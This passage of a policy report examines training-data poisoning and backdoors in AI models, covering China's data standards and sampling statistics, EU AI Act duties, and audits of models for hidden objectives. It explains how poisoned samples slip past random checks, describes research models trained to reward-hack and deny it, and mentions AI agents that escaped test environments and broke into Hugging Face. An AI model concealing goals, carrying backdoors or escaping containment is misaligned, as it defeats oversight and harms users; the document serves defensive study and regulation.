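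A service can also examine the adapted model without using the customer's data. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) degrade 100 clean photographs from a public collection so that the model guesses more, then check whether one word keeps appearing in its guesses. They report more than 90% accuracy on six attacks and three models. The method is designed to detect backdoors that insert a particular word, and it needs a known backdoored model to set its threshold.

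*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a check that needs only the suspect weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions. Its experiments used text models, including one with only about 410 million parameters, so the check may not work on a large multimodal model. Neither check identifies the samples that caused a backdoor, so a provider that finds one would still need the data to help an honest customer fix the problem.

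The provider can delete the images after training and keep only their hashes, the account name and the screening results. The customer could keep the originals and agree to produce them if someone later discovered a trigger. The provider could then use the hashes to confirm that they are the same files. If the customer refused or had lost the files, the provider could still withdraw the model.

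## China's sampling rules for training data

Most advice on checking training data lets developers decide how much to check, but China's standards for public AI services set minimums. Human reviewers should read at least 4,000 randomly chosen training samples, and at least 96% of those samples must be free of listed faults. The listed faults are mainly illegal and offensive content, so a dataset with a few hundred poisoned samples would normally pass.

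### Three standards and a filing system

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standards body issued three national standards in April 2025, which took effect on 1 November. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025; GB/T 45654, the basic standard) covers a whole service, from its training data to its handling of complaints. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025; GB/T 45652, the data standard) covers data in more detail. *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025; GB/T 45674, the annotation standard) covers the people who label data or write answers.

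The basic standard and the data standard apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. A hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own doctors seems to fall outside them.

*GB/T 45654-2025*, a catalogue entry from a standards seller, lists the basic standard as recommended, which is what the letters GB/T mean. The legal duty comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which have required providers of public services to carry out security assessments since August 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as the yardstick for these assessments. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the document. Under it, providers should assess themselves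 against its rules when they file a service with the authorities, and submit the report.

The basic standard builds on the 2024 document and also supports filing. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, a recommended standard becomes mandatory in practice once regulators refer to it in their enforcement measures.

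TC260's 2024 rules let providers do the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm. Providers could also use a different measure from the one in the rules if they explained it and proved that it was equally effective.

### Choosing and recording sources

Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, supplier or public dataset, a provider must check a random sample of it. The provider must not collect the data if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. A second check after collection uses the same limit. The provider must then filter all the remaining data for the same kinds of content. Neither the basic standard nor the data standard sets a sample size for the two checks.

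The rules on records are more useful against poisoning. The data standard requires providers to record the web address of data from the internet, the dataset and organisation names for data from outside parties, and a user identifier for data from customers. Any metadata a provider adds to a sample must include this information. For fine-tuning data written by another AI service, the provider must record the company behind the service, the version and the date. This would prevent the "ChatGPT, version unspecified" entries that Longpre and colleagues found in public datasets.

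The basic standard requires providers that buy data to have a contract and the supplier's commitments on the data's source, quality and safety, and to review the supplier's supporting material. If the supplier can't provide these, the provider must not use the data.

The data standard requires backups and encryption in transit but doesn't mention hashes or signatures. Records kept under it therefore wouldn't show whether someone had bought an expired domain and swapped an image hosted there.

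The data standard also requires each type of data, such as images or text in one language, to come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. This limits dependence on a single source only slightly, since one source could supply 99% of the images. Unlike the contributor caps discussed earlier, the 1% threshold is a minimum. In a collection of 10 million images, every source must supply at least 100,000, so a hospital archive of 20,000 carefully checked scans would be too small to qualify. Providers can still cap individual accounts within a source.

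### Rules for annotators

The annotation standard lists data poisoning among the risks it is meant to address. Before they start work, annotators must complete training and pass a test on the law, the annotation rules, the software, data security and recognising risky content. Those who later fail a retest lose their authorisation, and anyone who leaves or is disqualified must lose access to the data immediately.

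The organiser has to divide the work among four roles. Executors write or label the samples, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors inspect samples of everyone's work. The same person must not execute and review the same task, so a dishonest annotator can't approve their own poisoned answers unless they also control a reviewer's account.

The standard requires a more thorough review of safety data than of functional data. For safety data, which trains a model to respond safely, a reviewer must approve every item, and the organiser discards the batch if more than 5% of the items fail. For functional data, which teaches ordinary tasks such as describing a photograph, the standard explicitly requires only a manual check of some items from each batch and doesn't set a number. Most fine-tuning data for a multimodal model would be functional, and an attacker could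 most easily hide a false answer there.

Organisers must log what each user does on the annotation platform. When someone corrects an answer, the log must include both versions, with the time and the annotator's details for each. These logs would help to trace a dishonest annotator's other work.

In 2024, TC260 required providers to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, but the new standards' sections on annotators omit this rule. The rule is useful because reviewers in a hurry are more likely to miss a faint trigger.

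### Where the standards mention poison

The data standard recommends that providers test their data for poison and repair or remove what they find. It describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds many mislabelled or irrelevant samples to make the model worse overall. In the other, which closely resembles a backdoor attack, the attacker adds samples with particular features so that the model gives wrong outputs for particular inputs.

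But the Chinese text uses the word for "should" here, not "must", and the assessment method lists the check as optional, so a provider can skip it and still comply.

The duty to check the finished model is firmer. The basic standard requires regular inspections for backdoors, which the 2024 document did not. Assessors look for a technical plan and inspection records, but the standard doesn't specify how many backdoors the inspection method should be able to find.

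For specialist fields, the data standard requires a way to find false, misleading, invented or altered content in fine-tuning data. In medicine, this could catch a poisoned sample with a wrong diagnosis if the reviewer knows the subject. It might still miss a sample that pairs an ordinary-looking scan with a planted refusal.

### Which thresholds survived

The main numbers from 2024 remain, with some changes in how they apply.

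| Check | TC260 document, 2024 | Basic standard, 2025 | Data standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on illegal and unhealthy content per source | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Samples that people check | At least 4,000 from all training data | At least 4,000 for each type of data | At least 4,000 from all training data |
| Pass rate for that check | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Data that software checks | At least 10% | At least 10% for each type | At least 10% |
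| Pass rate for that check | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The basic standard has moved the sampling figures from its main requirements to an appendix of reference methods. The data standard includes them in its method for judging compliance and applies them to both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

The basic standard's version is stricter for images because a provider can't meet the minimum by checking mostly text. But its sampling rule doesn't specify how to count a sample that pairs an image with a question and answer. Like FineVision's ratings, separate checks of images and text would never compare the answer with the image.

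A sample fails if it contains a listed risk, and a planted refusal contains none. The list includes grossly inaccurate content, but mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. Many poisoned samples would therefore pass even a careful review.

### What a check of 4,000 samples can find

Acceptance sampling means deciding whether to accept a whole batch based on the number of faults in a random sample. The 96% rule allows up to 160 faulty samples in 4,000. A large dataset that is 3% faulty will pass more than 99.9% of the time, while one that is 5% faulty will pass only about 0.2% of the time. The size of the dataset hardly affects these figures, so 4,000 samples are enough to check even a huge dataset for visible, frequent faults.

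Rare poison is different. Suppose 250 of 100,000 samples are poisoned, the figure from the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. A random check of 4,000 would draw about ten of them. If a reviewer recognises each poisoned sample with probability r, the chance of noticing at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f · r)ᵇ

where f is the share of the dataset that people check and b is the number of poisoned samples. The standards give no value for r. Assuming 5%, which may be generous for a faint trigger and a plausible answer, the chance is 1 − 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 39%.

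The dataset would pass even if the reviewer recognised all ten and counted them as faults, because they would make up 0.25% of the sample and the limit is 4%.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the dataset, assuming 250 poisoned samples, a check of 4,000 samples and a 5% chance of recognising each poisoned sample checked.

| Samples in the dataset | Poisoned samples drawn, on average | Chance of drawing at least one | Chance of recognising at least one | Samples to check for a 95% chance of drawing one |
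|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 99% | 120 |
| 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% | 39% | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 5% | 12,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 119,000 |

Even the smallest dataset would pass, because 100 poisoned samples are fewer than the 160 faults allowed. In the largest, people would have to check about 119,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample, which would take nearly 2,000 hours at one minute each. They would have to check about 2.4 million for a 95% chance of recognising one.

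The software check doesn't have this problem with size, because it covers 10% of the data and so draws about 25 of the 250 poisoned samples however large the dataset is. It still fails, because its keywords and classifiers screen for the listed risks rather than for poisoned samples. A provider could add a poison filter to this step without changing the sampling rule.

### Better ways to choose samples

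The simplest improvement would be to drop the pass rate for poison, so that one confirmed poisoned sample stops the process and starts an investigation. An attacker is unlikely to have planted only one. The data standard already has a similar rule for other content. After a provider filters its fine-tuning data, assessors check at least 10% of it or 1,000 samples, and none may contain a known safety risk. If the regulator counted known signs of poisoning among those risks, a single one would fail the dataset.

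Providers can also choose which samples to check by source. Suppose a dataset of 10 million samples comes from 20,000 accounts with 500 samples each, and an attacker has poisoned half the samples from one new account. A random check of 4,000 samples would probably miss all 250 poisoned ones. If only 200 accounts are new, the provider could instead check 20 samples from each of them, also 4,000 in total. This check would include about ten poisoned samples and raise the chance of recognising at least one from 0.5% to about 39%.

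The real chance could be higher, because about half the samples the reviewer saw from that account would be poisoned. Sampling by source loses this advantage if the attacker uses old accounts or spreads the poison thinly over many accounts. It also depends on good records, and the source and user details that the data standard requires would help.

A third option is to sample by risk, using a filter's scores. If the 5,000 most suspicious samples in a set of 100,000 included 150 of the 250 poisoned ones, checking 4,000 of those 5,000 would draw about 120 poisoned samples, compared with ten in a random check of the same size. A provider would still need the random check to estimate how common ordinary faults are, because the suspicious samples don't represent the whole dataset. The standards allow the additional check because 4,000 is only a minimum.

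### Enforcement so far

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language legal review, describes a national campaign by Chinese regulators in 2025 that included checks on how companies manage training data. Local penalties that year mainly concerned unsafe content and failures to file or register services, rather than training data.

A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 addressed data poisoning more directly. AsiaOne's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse* lists "AI data poisoning" among its targets, along with weak security reviews and unregistered models. People's Daily Online's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) adds that officials would examine the security of training datasets.

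"Poisoning" may have a broader meaning here. *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (Johnson, 2026) describes a March 2026 state television programme about an "AI poisoning" industry, in which firms flooded the internet with fake reviews and product claims so that chatbots would recommend their clients. Such pages can influence a chatbot that searches the web even if they never enter its training data. The campaign may have targeted this practice at least as much as backdoors.

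Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The penalised cases it describes involved impersonation of public figures and sexual or other content harmful to minors, and none involved a poisoned training set.

Some evidence of compliance comes from the regulator, which told Xinhua that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data. Xinhua's report doesn't say how many samples the companies checked or whether they rejected any datasets. In the introduction to its translation of the basic standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely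 and release new models so quickly.

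## The EU AI Act's duties on training data

One article of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning as a threat that providers of high-risk AI systems must address, but that article won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Unlike China's standards, the Act doesn't specify how many training samples providers should check. Its duties on general-purpose models already apply, but they deal mainly with documentation, copyright and security.

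### High-risk systems

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of high-risk systems. One covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement. The other covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. In both groups, most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name.

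Article 10 requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. This includes how they collect data and where it comes from, how they label and clean it, and how they look for biases and gaps. The article makes no exception for fine-tuning data.

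The datasets must also be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A poisoned sample with a false answer is an error, so a provider arguably has to look for it. But Article 10 does not mention poisoning, and ordinary quality control could satisfy it. If 60 of 40,000 samples are poisoned, they make up only 0.15% of the dataset, and honest labelling mistakes could easily outnumber them.

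Article 15(5), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets a more specific duty. Providers must, "where appropriate", have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The duty also covers model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components, such as a third-party connector.

A filter alone would probably not be enough, because it only helps prevent and detect an attack. Responding to an attack and resolving it would also require the sample-level records discussed earlier.

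The words "where appropriate" give providers some room to argue. A company that gets all its scans from one hospital might claim that poisoning isn't a realistic risk, but that claim would be hard to defend if the company merged dozens of public datasets.

Paragraph 5 also begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which gives a provider only a weak argument that its own paid annotators are excluded. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, and an annotator hired to label images is still not authorised to plant a backdoor.

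A provider often can't tell whether a wrong answer is sabotage or a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes in its review of the technical research that either can change a model's behaviour. Article 15 covers errors and faults as well as attacks, so a provider has reason to deal with a suspicious sample without first proving who wrote it or why.

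### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and be built into many other products. Most well-known multimodal models probably qualify. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request the technical documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists the documentation's minimum contents, which depend on the model's size and risk. They include where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it. A provider could therefore have to describe its poison filter to the AI Office but not to the public.

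Providers of open models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to the plain-language summary in INNOQ's *Article 53*. They still have to publish the summary of training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

A model can pose a systemic risk because it is very capable or has a large effect on the EU market. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15, it doesn't mention data poisoning.

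The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, lists four measures in the code against insiders: background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, and checking training data for signs of tampering.

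Of the rules for general-purpose models, the fourth measure comes closest to a duty to look for poisoned data. ASIS mentions no method or detection rate for it. The code also calls for regular independent security reviews, and a reviewer could test the provider's check with planted samples.

### What outsiders learn from a public summary

According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the public summary should give an overview of the training data, list the main collections and explain the other sources. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but describes collections rather than individual samples. A provider that used FineVision could therefore list the dataset correctly without knowing that 90 of its samples were poisoned.

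A summary is more useful once someone has found poisoned data. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a public dataset, they could search the summaries for models trained on it, but only if providers name their datasets. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

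Detailed summaries also show attackers which sources to target. This risk is small for large public datasets, since attackers can guess that developers use them. Naming a small supplier with weak security could do more harm. A provider could name such suppliers to the AI Office and describe them more generally in public.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025. They can leave out information that they no longer have or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they explain the gap. The gaps are likely to be worst for datasets that people have repackaged many times. Longpre and colleagues found that these datasets often lose even their licence information.

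California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and it explicitly counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must say whether they cleaned or modified the data, but they don't have to show that it is free of poisoned examples.

### The timetable in December 2026

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

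| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to evaluate these models, restrict them and fine their providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for summaries of models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10 and 15 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit checks |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 10 and 15 for regulated products, such as medical devices |

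The delay can have a lasting effect because, as The Legal 500 explains, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change.

The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support a particular law, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have a joint committee working on standards for the AI Act. Its work on training data was under way by June 2025, when Davenport (2025) presented on it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in an article on the political agreement of May 2026 that the necessary standards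 were still not in place.

Providers can use international standards in the meantime. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, points to ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality and ISO/IEC 8183 on the AI data life cycle. But providers and regulators still have not agreed on how good a poison check has to be, which is the main question under Article 15. A European standard could answer it by setting minimum results for the planted-attack tests described earlier.

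### A hospital supplier's X-ray model

Suppose a company buys 40,000 chest X-rays and their written findings from an image broker. It fine-tunes an open multimodal model on them and sells the result to hospitals as software that drafts findings for radiologists.

The company is the provider of this system because it developed the software and sells it under its own name. The hospitals are deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. The broker isn't a provider of the system because it only sold images, and the company should use its contract with the broker to secure the records it will need. If a hospital built the same system for its own radiologists, it could count as the provider, because the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes organisations that put a system into service under their own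 name.

The company could also become the provider of a general-purpose model by changing the original one. In 2024, Taylor Wessing thought this likely for anyone who fine-tunes an existing model into a new general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a higher threshold. As a rough guide, the change must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 40,000 X-rays would normally take far less, so the duties under Article 53 stay with the original developer.

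The software is almost certainly high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing, the high-risk category covers medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, which includes most diagnostic imaging software. Articles 10 and 15 will apply to the company from 2 August 2028, in addition to device law. This could still change, because the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

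If the company starts selling the software in June 2028, it may avoid both articles until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether fine-tuning the same model on another 10,000 images would count as such a change. That update could introduce a new backdoor even if the rest of the software stayed the same.

Once the duties apply, the company will need a technical file. According to VDE, the file must describe the origin, scope and characteristics of each dataset, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and how the company tracks versions of the data. Article 74 gives the national authority access to the training data where its work requires this, so the authority could run its own filter.

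The table lists questions an authority could ask the company. The last column gives evidence that would answer each question well, although the Act doesn't require these particular forms of evidence.

| Question | Basis in the Act | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the X-rays come from? | Article 10, on the origin of data | The broker's contract, and the source hospital and collection date of each image |
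| Who wrote and checked the findings? | Article 10, on labelling and cleaning | Instructions to annotators, review results and a log of corrections |
| How did you look for poisoned samples? | Article 15, on data poisoning | The filter's recall and false-positive rate on planted X-ray samples, and what happened to each flagged sample |
| How did you check the open model? | Article 15, on model poisoning | A hash that matches the official release, and the results of any backdoor tests |
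| What would you do if you found a backdoor? | Article 15, on responding to attacks | Records linking each sample to the models trained on it, and an earlier model to return to |

The fourth row is the hardest for the company. Article 15 makes it responsible for guarding against poison in the open model, but the model's developer may be exempt from giving it any technical documentation. A matching hash shows only that the company has the same file as everyone else, and the developer's public summary won't reveal a backdoor either. The company would have to run its own tests on the model or choose one whose developer publishes more.

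The third row conflicts with another part of Article 10. At TraceGuard's false-positive rate of 16.2% on data that included chest X-rays, the company would lose about 6,500 clean scans. If most of them came from one hospital or showed one rare disease, the remaining data might no longer meet Article 10's requirement that data be representative. Comparing removal rates by hospital and patient group, as recommended earlier, would help the company show that it still complies.

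### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers.

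One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It may have included questions about insiders who tamper with data, but the published accounts don't mention poisoning. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, and it should at least make more datasets traceable. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

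The Commission then turned to AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including those that broke into Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents but didn't always know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report poisoning has the same weakness, because a provider can't report a backdoor it hasn't found.

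On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

If written answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how it can do this, including with independent experts. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the Commission to request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Training data isn't among the listed examples, but the list is open-ended and extends to any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission could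 therefore argue that it may inspect the data, though a provider might dispute this.

Some campaigners doubt that the EU has enough people and tools to use these powers well. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own statements, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. The same criticism applies to a provider's claim that it has checked its training data for tampering.

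## Auditing a finished model with and without its training data

A regulator or customer who doubts a provider's claims about its training data can ask for an audit of the model itself. Auditors do much better when they can also search the training data, because it may contain the trigger that activates a backdoor. Without the data, they have to guess the trigger, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

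### A blind test with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, seeking high scores from the system grading its answers rather than doing what users wanted, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

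*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API failed.

This result fits the idea that training data helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. The team that failed had only API access, without the weights or the data, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. It may also have been unlucky or less skilled. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the API-only team still had a one in four chance of being the one.

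The exercise also can't show how often auditors raise false alarms, because it used only one model, which had a hidden objective. A company that commissions an audit doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Repeating the test on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could run the test many more times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a text model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers also trained all 56 not to admit the behaviour when asked.

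The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, queried a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Audits using ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool, which had a second model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Access to the model's internal workings helped less. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or altered internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

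None of the 13 set-ups gave the investigator the training data, but one case suggests it could have helped. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, much like a backdoor with a trigger. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, apparently because such users had appeared in their training data. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor with the training data could have found those users with a text search.

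If access to a model's internals adds so little, the API-only team in the earlier exercise may have failed mainly because it lacked the training data. This inference is tentative because people may use the weights better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often overlooked good evidence.

### What the training data adds

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) compared audits with and without the training data. Their AI auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, examined 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight malicious and five harmless, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. They repeated every audit 20 times with each set of tools.

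The table shows how often audits detected a malicious model when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a malicious model scores higher than a harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUC |
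|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions and a safety test with suspected triggers added | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
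| The same, with summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning a model without its training data was hardly better than guessing, because many of the malicious models seemed safe until a question contained the trigger. With the data, the auditor could work out the trigger and then try it. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the auditor find an attack in which only 1% of the samples were malicious. It usually missed this attack when it read samples one at a time.

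The 1% column is unreliable because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single high score can move the threshold. This probably explains the jump from 4.2% to 56.2% in the last two rows, which barely differ in the 5% column. The auditor was also looking for harmful behaviour in text models, so these figures don't cover a backdoor that makes a multimodal model misread X-rays.

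Training data mainly helps an auditor by shortening the list of triggers to test. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible one-token triggers and 2.5 billion two-token ones. Testing each on 20 questions would take a million queries for single tokens and 50 billion for pairs. If a search of the data finds 40 phrases that repeatedly appear with oddly similar answers, the auditor needs only 800 queries to test them. The reduction in queries should be even greater for images, where a trigger could be almost any pattern in any position, although none of these studies tested that.

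Provenance records let the auditor start with the riskiest sources, such as new accounts and recently sold web domains. The data can then help confirm a suspected backdoor. Suppose the auditor finds 90 training images with the same small patterned square, each paired with a refusal. They add the square to 200 new photographs, and the model refuses to answer questions about 170 of them, compared with 3 without it. This is strong evidence of a backdoor. To find out whether the 90 samples caused it, the developer can fine-tune the original model again without them. If the refusals stop, the samples were almost certainly responsible. If they continue, the data may contain more poisoned samples, or the original model may already have had the backdoor.

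### What TrojAI learned from weights alone

Many organisations use models whose training data they will never see. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied how to check such models for backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. The programme's initial scope did not include finding poisoned samples in a dataset.

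The testers trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research teams used a set of labelled models to build detectors, which they submitted as packaged software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the software offline on hidden models, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand.

One team's detector calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as their average and spread, and learned how these differed between clean and backdoored models. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five of its seven reported rounds. Those five covered malware detection, language processing and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The AUC was only 0.75 for finding objects in images and 0.72 in another malware round.

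Such detectors need example models to learn from, and a buyer with a single model may have none. Their accuracy also fell as models got larger in a comparison that used the same dataset and type of trigger. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct a possible trigger. According to the report, it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computation.

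Detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1 in a round on large language models. That round had only 12 test models, and the backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, the same kind of change lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for the median detector. Auditors should therefore ask how well a detector finds less reliable backdoors in models like theirs.

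Despite those perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The triggers in the round were fixed phrases, so the scores don't contradict this assessment.

None of the rounds listed in the report tested a model that takes both images and text, and the largest models tested had about 9 billion parameters. The report found that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another. Its results therefore give little reason to trust weight inspection of a large multimodal model.

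Detection was much easier when the testers had fine-tuned many models from the same original, because a detector could examine how the weights had changed from that original. Developers should therefore give auditors the original model along with the fine-tuned one.

TrojAI also found that clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. For instance, a model may associate cows with grass because most of its training photographs of cows show grass. An auditor with only the weights may struggle to tell this from sabotage, but one who also has the training data could see that the photographs came from many unrelated sources and were probably not planted.

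### From a behaviour back to the samples

When an audit finds a backdoor, the people responsible for the data learn what to look for. How much this helps depends on how clearly the auditor can describe the trigger.

TrojAI researchers tested whether people could recognise a trigger reconstructed from an image classifier. Their method uses generative AI to turn the reconstruction into a clearer picture. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from these pictures, choosing from eight options each time, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. While 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, only 17% recognised a strawberry and 13% a jaguar-fur texture. A data team could search its images for clownfish straight away, but would probably search for the wrong thing if given the jaguar-fur picture.

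If the trigger is unclear, the team can search for the planted answer instead. For example, it could collect every refusal in the training data and compare those from the same account, as it would with samples flagged by a filter. The auditor then tests any new pattern on the model.

### What outside auditors need

The investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows how restricted an outside examination can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor looking for poisoned data under these terms could find a suspicious pattern but be unable to test it.

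*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends much deeper access. At a minimum, auditors should be able to query the system through an API with generous limits. They should also see non-public material such as incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. An audit for poisoned data would also need the training samples and their provenance records.

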